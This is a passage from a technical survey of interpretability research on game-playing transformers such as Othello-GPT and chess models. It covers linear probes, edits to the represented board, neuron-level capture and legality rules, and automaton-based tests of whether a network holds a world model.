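These successes all came from a network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that the same techniques had given poor results on the Othello network trained on human games. He suspected that the human dataset was too small and turned to chess, where far more games are available.

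Karvonen trained two transformers, with eight and sixteen layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The eight-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the sixteen-layer network 99.8%. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't replaying stored games.

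A linear probe for chess assigns each square one of 13 labels, one for an empty square and one for each type of piece on each side. The best probes were right on 99.1% of squares for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger, compared with about 75% for untrained networks.

To edit the board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. He repeated this for 5,000 positions.

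| Network | Legal on the board without the piece | Legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The rise in legal moves from about 41% to about 91% does not by itself show that the edit removed the piece from a represented board. Without the edit, most illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. An edit that only made the network less likely to move that piece would also raise the score, since most moves by other pieces stay legal.

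The last column is harder to explain that way. After the edit, the network sometimes moved other pieces onto the deleted piece's square, which is legal only if the piece is gone. The gap between the two columns implies that at least 6.6% of the larger network's moves, and 8.6% of the smaller one's, were legal on the edited board but illegal on the original.

Karvonen also looked for the players' skill, which isn't part of the state. Estimating a player's skill can help a network predict their next move. Records of human games include Elo ratings, which rise with playing strength, and he trained linear probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probes were right 88.6% of the time for the smaller network and 90.5% for the larger, compared with about 70% for untrained networks.

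For the skill edit, he used a difference of averages instead of a probe direction. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and either added this difference to the network or subtracted it. The edited networks played 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, some from the normal starting position and some after 20 random moves. The table gives the share of points won, counting a draw as half a point.

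| Network and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Almost any disturbance might make a network play worse, so the last column is weak evidence, even though over 98% of moves stayed legal. The improvement after random starts is stronger evidence. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like the play of weak players, so the network continues the game as weak players would, and adding the vector partly corrects this. In support, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The vector is a difference of averages, so it would also include any other ways in which strong and weak players' games may differ. But the network clearly has some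 ability that it does not use by default, and the edit makes it use more of that ability.

### One network, several rule sets

The networks discussed so far were trained on games in which a given record always leads to the same board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues trained each network on games from two rule sets, so the same record could lead to different boards. One pair was Othello and NoMidFlip, in which the middle of a captured line does not flip. Another was Othello and DelFlank, which has a different starting board, allows a move next to any disc of the player's own colour, and removes captured discs.

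In linear probes trained separately on each game's records, the Othello and NoMidFlip directions for the same square and content had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, although a suitable rotation raised it above 0.90 in most layers, compared with about 0.68 for shuffled directions.

Chawla and colleagues then edited the board in one game with the probe from the other. These edits were nearly as effective as edits with the matching probe. This is expected for NoMidFlip, since the two probes are almost the same. The DelFlank result is more informative, but it is still compatible with two representations that only partly overlap. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the right direction still moves the activations substantially in that direction, and the edits were made at all eight layers, which the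 researchers note may be more than is needed.

Chawla and colleagues used a third pair of games to test whether the shared representation depends on the names of the squares. Their game Iago has the same rules as Othello, but its tokens are scrambled, so the token for one square stands for another. The directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03, no better than chance, but one rotation raised it to 0.98. They also estimated a single rotation from the activations. When they ran an Othello record through the network and applied this rotation at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

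Some records, such as "F5 D6 C5 B4 D3 G5", are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. A network cannot determine from such a record which game it comes from. The best it can do is estimate the probability of each game and weight each board's legal moves by that game's probability.

Chawla and colleagues found that the network computes a separate signal for which game is being played. The signal arises mainly in the second step of the fourth layer, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. To test whether the network uses the signal, they edited it in records that fit both games and measured the probability on moves legal in only one of them. Before the edit, moves legal only in Othello received 48% of that probability. Pushing the signal towards Othello raised their share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. As a control, they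 made the same kind of edit to the next most relevant head in the fifth layer, which had no effect.

The two games differ only in their update rules, so the signal carries information about how moves change the board, and the network's predictions depend on that signal. This is some evidence for a world model in the fuller sense, but the network could use the signal to choose between two sets of learned predictions without applying either update rule to a board.

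With Othello and DelFlank, the network behaved differently on records that fit both games. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still fit Othello at the tenth move. At the fifth layer, the Othello probe was right on about 99% of squares in these shared records, and the DelFlank probe on about 67%. Pushing the network towards DelFlank at the second layer raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%. The network seems to settle early on the Othello board and largely abandon the DelFlank one. So a network can use much the same format for two games without keeping both boards accurately in every case. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so it is unclear how much these details would vary between training runs.

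### Side effects, strength and layers

Editing one square can change others. Adding α*w* raises the score for the intended label, but it also changes the score for any other label with direction *v* by α(*w* · *v*). This change is zero only if the two directions are at right angles, and for neighbouring squares they often are not.

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin's report from a research fellowship at the University of Chicago, gives an example from a retrained Othello-GPT. Baldwin changed A1 from white to black in a position where this should not have affected the legal moves. The probe then read B2 as black too, and the network gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board he intended but illegal on the board the probe now read. He could not tell whether the network itself mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation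 between them. Karvonen found something similar in chess, where deleting one pawn made the other pawns less distinct.

Baldwin avoided the problem by replacing the whole board. He chose a new board, used the inverse of the probe's table of weights to convert it into a vector of 512 numbers, and overwrote the residual stream with that vector. This may destroy any information that the probe does not capture. After an edit in a middle layer, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though its probabilities were not perfect. In about 28,000 such edits, the fourth and fifth layers worked best. This is good evidence that the later layers need little at that position beyond the contents of the squares, although their attention steps can still draw on the original record.

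The effect of an edit depends heavily on the layer. After an edit to one layer of Karvonen's smaller network, the share of moves legal on the edited board was 7.7% for the first layer, 85.5% for the best middle layer and 42.5% for the last. Editing the last layer gave about the same share as no edit, while editing the first gave a far lower one, so the early edit must have damaged the network's predictions. Li and colleagues explain that the middle should work best because early layers have no reliable board to edit yet, and too little computation remains after the last ones to turn a new board into new moves.

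The strength of an edit also affects whether it succeeds. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found that edits to a chess-playing transformer should weaken exponentially with the length of the input if the outputs are to remain valid. Karvonen estimated how much a fixed strength lowers the success rate by trying a range of strengths for each position and keeping one that gave legal moves. This raised the success rate to about 98%, which is an upper bound because the method uses the right answer to choose the edit.

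Researchers report the best of many settings, which may make the published numbers somewhat too good. But this can't explain a fall in average errors from 2.7 to 0.1 over a thousand positions when the same setting applies to all of them. A strong edit may also push the activations out of distribution, where the network's behaviour is weak evidence of what it normally does. Baldwin saw this happen in a network he trained on games in which each player preferred one corner of the board. A probe could identify the preferred corner with 99% accuracy, but editing this feature changed the network's top move only with careful tuning, and it disturbed the network's representation of the board. With stronger edits, the network gave all moves similar probabilities, legal or not.

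Activations far outside the normal range would probably produce incoherent output of this kind, and are much less likely to produce exactly the legal moves of a particular edited board. The worry is therefore more serious when an edit fails, since the editing method may be the cause, or when the edit's target is loosely specified.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, using a linear probe for absolute pins, in which a piece can't legally move because it shields its king. Changing the activations along the probe's direction altered the network's evaluation of positions. But two controls, one of them a placebo direction for a broader concept, led to caveats about what this implies for behaviour. The Othello edits face a stricter test because the network must produce a particular set of moves, while a shift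 in an evaluation could have many causes.

### When a readable board can't be edited

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) give the clearest evidence that reading the board inside a network and editing it do not always succeed together. They kept the network and the methods fixed and simplified the rules of Othello in two ways. In the "adjacent" games, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. In the "no-flip" games, discs never change colour.

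They tried three kinds of edit: a vector addition based on the linear probe, gradient descent through a two-layer probe, and an "inverse map". The inverse map is a small network trained on pairs of boards and activations to produce activations for a given board. Its output overwrites the residual stream at one layer. They scored each edit on the squares whose legality it should change. A score of −1 means the predictions still match the original board, and +1 means they match the edited one. The probes have a separate score, where 0 means no better than guessing each square's most common content and 1 means perfect.

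| Rules | Linear probe on move record | Linear probe on network | Vector addition | Gradient descent | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

In the last game, a probe can read the board perfectly, but no edit has any real effect. Without flips, the standard placement rule always puts the same colour of disc on a given square, so a probe can infer the colour from occupancy. The network never needs to represent colour separately, and training gives it no information about which moves would be legal if a disc had the other colour.

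The adjacent game without flips is more puzzling, because legal moves there do depend on colour. Brodjian and colleagues found that the inverse map could edit this network under narrower conditions. It scored +0.88 when they swapped the colours of two discs to make a board that a game could reach. It also scored +0.86 on edits to single discs, which make boards that no game could reach, when they fitted the map at only one point in the game. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the board, since another method may succeed.

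A successful edit also doesn't prove that the network uses the edited variable. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a simple scene of two discs drifting across a flat area, which the network receives only as a one-dimensional image. Linear probes could read the discs' positions fairly well, but edits along the probes' directions failed. After an edit, the probe read exactly the new position, but the discs in the predicted image didn't move. Edits with the inverse map did move them. Brodjian and colleagues traced this to the network having already partly constructed the next image by its middle layers. The inverse map had learned to write that partial image into the activations. The researchers could therefore control the network by specifying positions, although the network may never have used positions itself.

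An Othello edit might similarly write the new moves, rather than a new board, into the activations. If so, it should work best near the output. But in standard Othello, vector addition and the inverse map were most effective after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards, even though the board can still be read there. Plain vector addition also worked in Othello, although it failed in the moving scene.

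In the standard Othello positions tested, including boards that no game can reach, the successful edits therefore show that the later layers compute the predicted moves at least partly from the represented contents of the squares. The edits do not show that the later layers apply one general rule for legal moves, because a large set of surface heuristics would respond to an edit in the same way if they took the contents of squares as input instead of the moves in the record.

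These edits also provide little evidence about how moves change the board. An edit at the last position affects the next prediction, but after another move, the network relies mostly on a history that still describes the old board. Brodjian and colleagues made an edit last over several moves by rewriting that history as well.

Two other edits bear more directly on how the network updates the board. Nanda and colleagues took a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the direction for "flipped". The network's errors, measured against the board on which that disc had kept its colour, fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the information about flips affects the predicted moves, though this edit was less precise than the edits to the board itself. After the first layer, Baldwin changed the network's representation of whose turn it was. In later layers, the represented board changed to fit the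 new order of colours, but with mistakes in some squares.

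## Whether the board is computed by one rule or by many local ones

Successful edits show that Othello-GPT's later layers use a represented board, but not how the earlier layers produce that board from a list of moves. A programmer would do it with a short loop:

1. Put the four starting discs on the board.
2. Take the next move in the record and place a disc of the moving player's colour on that square.
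3. Look outward from the new disc in all eight directions. Wherever an unbroken run of enemy discs ends at one of the player's own, flip the run.
4. Change players, unless the opponent has no legal move.
5. Go back to step 2 until the record ends.

The program lists the legal moves by repeating the search in step 3 from every empty square and keeping the squares where at least one disc would flip. One rule for captures covers every square, direction and stage of the game, so the program works as well on an unusual board as on a common one. A network might instead have learned hundreds of separate rules, each for a few squares, and these might work only on boards like those in training.

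### Sixty moves and eight layers

Othello-GPT can't run this loop as written, because eight layers are too few to replay sixty moves one at a time. Each layer also processes all the moves in a record in parallel, so a component that computes flips can't take its own earlier results as input.

A shallow network can sometimes reach the same answer by another route. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems that have a finite number of states and change by a fixed rule:

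*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

In Othello, *q* is the board and the player to move, σ is the move, and δ is the update rule. A transformer can follow such a system step by step if it has one layer per step. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it computes the same states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the sequence length.

The simplest case is a light switch that each input either toggles or leaves alone. A model can find the final state by counting the toggles and checking whether the total is odd, without following the switch through the sequence. One layer is enough because attention can add up information from all earlier positions at once. Liu and colleagues also give a two-layer solution for a walker in a corridor who steps left or right and stays put when a wall blocks the way. It works for a corridor of any length, and it finds the most recent contact with a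 wall instead of tracing the whole walk.

They also prove that a shortcut exists for every finite system. Any move can be treated as a function that turns one board into another. One layer can combine moves 1 and 2 into a single function, moves 3 and 4 into another, and so on. The next layer combines those pairs into fours. Each layer doubles the span, so six layers cover 64 moves.

The difficulty is that a combined function has to specify a result for every board it might be applied to, and in the general construction the length of the network's vectors grows with the number of states. Sixty squares with three possible contents each have about 4 × 10²⁸ arrangements. Many can't occur in play, but those that can are still far too many for Othello-GPT's vectors of 512 numbers to cover this way. The proof therefore shows only that eight layers are enough in principle. A much smaller exact solution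 may exist, because Othello has a lot of structure that the general construction ignores.

Training may also fail to find a shortcut that exists. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment with sequences of 64 steps, close to the length of an Othello game, for which theory suggested that six layers would be enough. Training produced accurate solutions for more than half of the systems tested, but the number of layers needed did not always match the prediction, and for some systems even ten were too few. Liu and colleagues had more success training shallow networks, but the shortcuts those networks learned were brittle and did badly on sequences unlike the training data, including sequences of other lengths. Both studies trained their networks on the correct states, which Othello-GPT never receives.

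### A neuron for one line of squares

Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager (2024) traced Othello-GPT's individual neurons to look for the method it had learned. The second step of each layer contains 2,048 neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, if the sum is high enough, adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled in proportion to the sum. A researcher can tell which squares a neuron affects, and how, by comparing its vector with the probe's directions.

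Empty squares are simple to identify, because a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if it appears in the move record. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, one of the group's working notes, describes a first-layer neuron for each of the 60 playable squares that fires only when that square is the latest move. One attention head carries this information forward from the previous move, and another from two moves back. Other heads draw on all of one player's earlier moves and probably handle the rest, though the note doesn't verify this.

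Colours are harder. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one neuron in the second layer, known as L1N421 because researchers number the layers from 0. It concerns the squares A4, B4, C4 and D4, which run in a straight line from the edge of the board to the centre. The neuron implements this rule:

If A4 is the latest move, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

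Captured discs are correctly labelled "yours" here because the player who has just moved is now the opponent of the player to move. D4 is a central square and never empty, which may be why the rule doesn't check it. But a capture along this line needs a run of enemy discs ending in one of the player's own, and the neuron checks none of these colours. A move to A4 might capture discs in another direction and none along this line.

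The note compares the rule with 50 games:

| B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | Neuron fires | Right about B4 and C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both belong to the player who moved | 37 | yes | yes |
| At least one is empty | 6 | no | yes |
| Both occupied, at least one belongs to the other player | 7 | yes | no |

So when the neuron fires, it is right about these two squares in 37 of the 44 games. In the other seven, the probe did not read the correct colours until a later layer, the fifth at the latest. Other parts of the network must have corrected the error.

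The note also traces how L1N421's activation comes to depend on B4. A first-layer neuron that detects a move to A4 makes L1N421 more likely to fire. Another first-layer neuron makes it less likely to fire, unless three attention heads have brought forward the information that B4 came earlier in the record. Something similar presumably happens for C4, but the note doesn't investigate it.

This is a detailed account of a small part of the computation. In the position where the tracing began, the rule explained 20–25% of the change in C4's colour between the first two layers. Two other neurons that push discs on the same line in the same direction accounted for a good part of the rest. Unlike the programmer's rule, this one doesn't carry over to other lines of the board.

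Lin and colleagues suspected that the network computes the whole board using a great many rules of this kind, which they called a bag of heuristics. As evidence, they noted that the probe's reading of a square often moves back and forth over the first five layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up rules that are usually but not always right. They presented this explanation as a best guess in an interim report and said they could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules. Their caution was appropriate, because one well-understood neuron and some fluctuating readings are not much evidence about how the network computes 64 squares.

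### Copying colours and flipping discs

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, Maar (2025) proposes a more uniform mechanism for part of the board computation. Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, so the network could copy the previous board and change the few squares that the latest move affects. Maar suggests that the attention heads do the copying by taking something like a weighted average of each square's colour at earlier positions in the record. They give more weight to recent positions and the most weight to positions where the disc flipped, so the result is roughly the disc's colour after its last flip.

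In one example, the network's first layer left D3 with the wrong colour at move 18. At the next position, the second layer's attention step corrected it, apparently by drawing on move 16, when the disc had flipped. A single neuron in the same layer then marked D3 as flipped by the latest move and correctly reversed its colour again.

Maar tested how much of the copying this explains by reducing the residual stream to its average plus the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped", and passing only that through the attention heads. Over 64,000 games, the colours that the probe read from the result matched those from the real attention output 81.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the "flipped" direction alone. With all three directions, the match reached 97% for some squares, layers and stages of the game. Maar calls the mechanism a rough approximation, which seems right. These figures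 measure agreement with the network's own attention output, which may be wrong about the board.

If the account is roughly correct, the network does something closer to the programmer's loop than to applying a set of unconnected rules. Every position in the record has its own draft of the board. Each layer can copy colours from the drafts that the layer below made for earlier positions, then adjust them for captures, so all the drafts improve together. Maar also found that within each layer the probe's reading is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. This would fit correct boards spreading further along the record with each layer, although positions early in a game may just be easier.

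Maar could not explain how the model computes flips. He defined a set of exact capture rules, each specifying a disc at the far end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip. He assigned neurons to a rule if they were clearly more active when it applied. Then, for a given move, he left on only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and fixed all the others at their average activation. If those neurons did the flipping, the right discs should still have flipped. But the result was no better than with every neuron fixed at its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons had been assigned to rules that most of the layer was left on.

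Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. He adds that he tested only one kind of rule, that his criterion for assigning neurons could have been stricter, and that his code may have contained a bug. His rules also require the right colours all along the line, whereas L1N421 ignores colour. The failure is therefore evidence against the model having one or a few neurons for each exact capture, but much weaker evidence against it using many crude rules that overlap and correct each other.

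### Rules that pick out legal moves

The evidence for local rules is stronger in the second half of the computation, where the network goes from the board to the legal moves. In the example from the previous section, White can play G5 because F5, E5 and D5 are black and C5 is white. This is one of the patterns that make G5 legal. Each square has 15 to 18 such patterns, one for each direction and number of captured discs that fit on the board. There are about a thousand for all the squares together.

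Lin and colleagues searched for neurons that detect these patterns. Across 60,000 boards, they found 610 that each fired almost exactly when a pattern from a particular group made a move legal, with F1 scores above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered about three quarters of the patterns. Switching off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, while switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15%. They suggest that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since a network trained on random games should give all legal moves equal probability.

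They also found "clock" neurons, which respond to how many moves have been played, not which ones. A corner can't be legal in the first few moves and is much more likely to be legal near the end, so the move number alone helps predict which moves are legal. Unlike the pattern neurons' rules, a rule based only on the move number is fully a surface heuristic, because it predicts from the record of moves without using the board.

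*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended this search to the whole network by fitting a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether E2 is "mine" or D3 has just flipped, and predicts an activation at the end of each path. The tests could use the contents of the squares, the latest move, and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Neurons that the trees predicted well were most common in the sixth and seventh layers (numbered 5 and 6 in the paper), and these were the neurons that detect legal moves.

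The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy when Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees. Accuracy fell sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation, and it fell most for neurons in those two layers.

Removing a lot of neurons from a layer might do damage whatever they compute, so the researchers also ran a more specific test. For each playable square they chose two patterns that would make it legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board:

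| Probability of the move fell to | Legal by the matching pattern | Legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| less than 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| less than 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| less than 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons therefore help detect particular patterns. But in about two thirds of the positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal. Singh and colleagues accept that their trees miss part of the computation. A tree with four questions can't fully describe a neuron that depends on five squares, and some of the computation may be spread across groups of neurons.

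Maar gave the second step of the last layer only two inputs, the residual stream as it stood after the first layer and the output of the last attention step. The network's most probable move was then illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. Most of the middle layers' contribution therefore seems to pass through the last attention step, and pattern neurons may affect the output less directly than their weights suggest.

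All these trees take the board as input. They show that many neurons in the later layers apply local rules to the contents of squares, which is consistent with the successful edits, but they explain little about how the model computes those contents. The evidence on that step is still mainly L1N421 and Maar's partial account of copying.

### When a move breaks the rules

Illegal moves offer another way to study what the network has learned about the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts them into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without capturing anything, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make.

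They first had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, sampling each move from the network's own probabilities. The probability of an illegal move rose to 7.1% at move 58. They describe this in the main text as the chance that the next move is illegal, but define it in the appendix as the chance of an illegal move at any point in the game so far. A cumulative probability tends to rise even if every move is equally risky, so the curve isn't evidence that late positions are harder. Of the 1,000 generated games, 115 contained an illegal move, which is roughly one chance in 500 per move. Li and colleagues reported a much lower error rate, 0.01%, because they counted only the network's single most probable move, while random sampling occasionally picks an improbable one.

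Cao and colleagues also tested whether the represented board changes as the capture rule requires. They compared two legal moves in the same position, one that flips a certain disc and one that does not, and the probe's reading of that disc differed strongly between the two moves. The network's representation therefore responds correctly to captures, whatever method produces the response.

They then inserted illegal moves into randomly generated legal games and tried to detect them from the activations after the sixth layer. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing would give 0.5. A linear probe trained to recognise illegal moves reached 0.94. The researchers also wanted a detector that needs no labelled examples, and used the distance between the activations at consecutive positions:

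*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖

They compared each distance with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game and looked for a run of unusually short steps after the suspect move. This method scored about 0.68, or about 0.75 when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents them as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set.

A detector at this level is far from reliable, since it flagged 37% of the legal moves used for comparison at the threshold the researchers chose for the raw activations. It is also unclear why the steps are short. A move that captures nothing should change the board less than usual, which might be the reason. But then placing a disc on an occupied square should be the easiest violation to detect, because it doesn't even fill a new square, and it was among the harder ones, with a score of 0.60. Cao and colleagues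 did not test whether changing the activations would cause or prevent an illegal move, and they leave causal claims to later work. Their results are compatible with one capture rule and with many, since either could produce a board that changes correctly after legal moves and differently after illegal ones.

### Whether many rules can be one model

Suppose Lin and colleagues are right, and the represented board comes entirely from local rules. Does the network still have a world model?

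One argument for counting a board computed by many local rules as a world model is that a world model is defined by what it represents and how the network uses it, not by how many rules produce it. The neuron L1N421, for example, changes the represented contents of three squares rather than predicting a next move, and the rules for every move that depends on those squares can then use the result. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda likewise describes many early circuits that together compute a single world model and many late circuits that each use it. A bag of surface heuristics in the strict sense would compute each prediction separately from the game record, without a shared board.

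Singh and colleagues provide some evidence that the network keeps only one copy of the board that a linear probe can read. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after the sixth layer and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than chance.

Readers of Lin and colleagues' report also objected that any fast parallel computation looks like a bag of local rules when its parts are examined individually. One compared the network to a circuit that adds two numbers in a few steps. Each component performs a trivial operation on a few bits, and none looks like an algorithm for addition. Similarly, an ordinary program for checking legal Othello moves runs on a processor as a long series of local checks. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. Another reader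 doubted that a network of this size and shape could do much better than separate rules. Even a general test for captures would have to run separately for each square and direction within a single pass, so it might take no fewer resources than a separate set of neurons for each.

This argument is convincing for the step from board to moves. The board has only 64 squares, so only about a thousand patterns make a move legal. A complete and accurate list of them would give the right answer on every board, so it would be the rule for legal moves, written out case by case. The pattern neurons come fairly close to such a list. Calling them heuristics seems misleading, since the best of them are almost never wrong about the patterns they detect.

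The argument is weaker for the step from moves to board. L1N421 ignores colour, which the capture rule never does, so it isn't a special case of that rule. It is a heuristic that is right most of the time in random games, and the network gets the correct board only because other components correct its errors. A short description of Othello wouldn't be enough to derive this heuristic without a description of which positions are common in the training games. A board computed from such heuristics is accurate where their errors cancel out, and they may not cancel in positions unlike those in training.

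A world model in the fuller sense also includes how moves change the board. The programmer's update rule works on any board. L1N421 takes its information about B4 from whether B4 appears in the record, so it could not update a board that came from another source, such as an imagined one. Maar's copying mechanism is closer to a real update, since it passes on colours that the network has already computed. Singh and colleagues regard it as a global mechanism of a kind that their rules don't cover. If copying accounts for most of the board, the local rules may only supply adjustments.

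So local rules can count as a world model in the narrower sense, which requires only that the network represent a state and use it. Othello-GPT seems to do this in ordinary positions, however it computes the board. Whether it also has an update rule that works on unfamiliar boards depends on how the copying and the local rules combine. Testing this requires positions where different methods would fail in different ways.

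### Boards that would tell them apart

Editing the model's representation of the board in the middle layers can't show whether the model computes the board by one rule or by many local ones, because the edit skips the step from moves to board. Testing that step requires an unusual board produced by an unusual sequence of moves.

One test would be to train a new network on random games, leaving out every game with a capture along a particular line, say from A4 towards the centre. The network would still learn from captures on every other line. If it learned a general rule for captures, it should flip the right discs the first time a capture occurs on the missing line. If it relies on local rules like L1N421, it should fail on that line and work normally elsewhere. Li and colleagues left out a quarter of the game tree, but that is not an equivalent test because captures along every line still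 occurred in the other three quarters.

Researchers could check which positions produce errors in the existing network. If it uses many local rules, errors should be more frequent after rare captures, such as a run of six discs from one edge to the other, and in positions where several crude rules fail at once. One such rule would fail on a move to A4 beside two occupied squares that the move doesn't capture, and researchers could search for records in which many other rules fail at the same time. They could start with the illegal moves that Cao and colleagues collected.

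A general update rule limited to eight layers would also make mistakes, but probably different ones. If the network improves its estimate of the board layer by layer, it should have trouble with long chains of captures in which each capture depends on the colours left by the one before, because working out the colours would take more steps than there are layers. This should happen even if every capture in the chain is of a common type. Errors that become more frequent as these chains get longer would therefore suggest a general update rule with too few layers, while errors that become more frequent as patterns get rarer would suggest many local rules.

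## Testing whether different routes to one state are treated alike

Researchers can test whether a network is coherent across histories without looking inside it, by comparing its predictions after records that lead to the same state and after records that lead to different states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a set of scores in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They applied the scores mainly to the taxi models, which nearly always predicted a legal turn but did badly on most of the scores.

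### Recovering an automaton

These scores require a world whose rules the researcher knows exactly. Vafa and colleagues assume this world is a *deterministic finite automaton*, the kind of finite system with a fixed update rule that Liu and colleagues studied. "Deterministic" means that the current state and the next token determine the next state. Any illegal token leads to a reject state with no way out, so a sequence is legal if it never reaches that state.

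For a taxi, the tokens are mostly compass directions, and the state includes the destination because it determines where the route may end.

Let *L*(*q*) be the set of all continuations, of any length, that are legal from state *q*. Let *M*(*s*) be the set of continuations that the network can generate after the record *s*, meaning that it gives each of their tokens a probability above zero. The network *recovers* the automaton if

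*M*(*s*) = *L*(*q*)

for every legal state *q* and every record *s* that leads to *q*. This is a strict standard, since the network must be able to produce every legal continuation and no illegal ones.

Vafa and colleagues prove that recovery is equivalent to giving positive probability, after every legal record, to every legal next token and no others. A continuation is legal exactly when each of its tokens is legal in the state reached so far, so a network that is right about every next token is also right about every continuation. The converse holds because a next token is a continuation of length one.

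This result applies only to a network that is right about every token after every record. A network can be right almost every time and still be far from recovery, so the result does not justify the usual check of counting how often a network's predicted moves are legal.

### Connect-4 with a thousand rows

Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and each disc falls to the lowest free place. Play continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is a column number, and it is legal unless that column is full. The state is therefore the number of discs in each column.

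Now take a model that ignores the record and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7. It contains no information about the board, and its predictions can only be illegal when at least one column is full. With 1,000 rows, each count can take 1,001 values, and 1,000 of them leave room for another disc. The share of boards with no full column is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

so the model is certain to make a legal prediction in over 99% of states.

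The example is artificial, but the same problem can occur in other worlds. Many Manhattan intersections allow the same turns, so a network could confuse two of them and still predict a legal turn. The mistake would only show up later in the route.

### Interiors and boundaries

The length of the continuation needed to tell two states apart depends on the pair. Two records are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, implies that the smallest automaton for a set of rules has one state for each class of equivalent records. Any two different states in that automaton can therefore be told apart by at least one continuation that is legal from only one of them.

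Vafa and colleagues divide the continuations accordingly. The *interior* of a pair of states *q*₁ and *q*₂ contains everything that is legal from both:

*L*(*q*₁) ∩ *L*(*q*₂)

The *boundary*, *B*(*q*₁, *q*₂), contains the continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but become illegal from *q*₂ only at their last token. Removing that token leaves a continuation in the interior.

Vafa and colleagues show how large an interior can be with two Connect-4 boards that have the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation in the boundary has four moves, while the interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves, none of which distinguishes the boards. A random continuation would be a poor test of whether a network can tell such boards apart, so the scores use the boundary.

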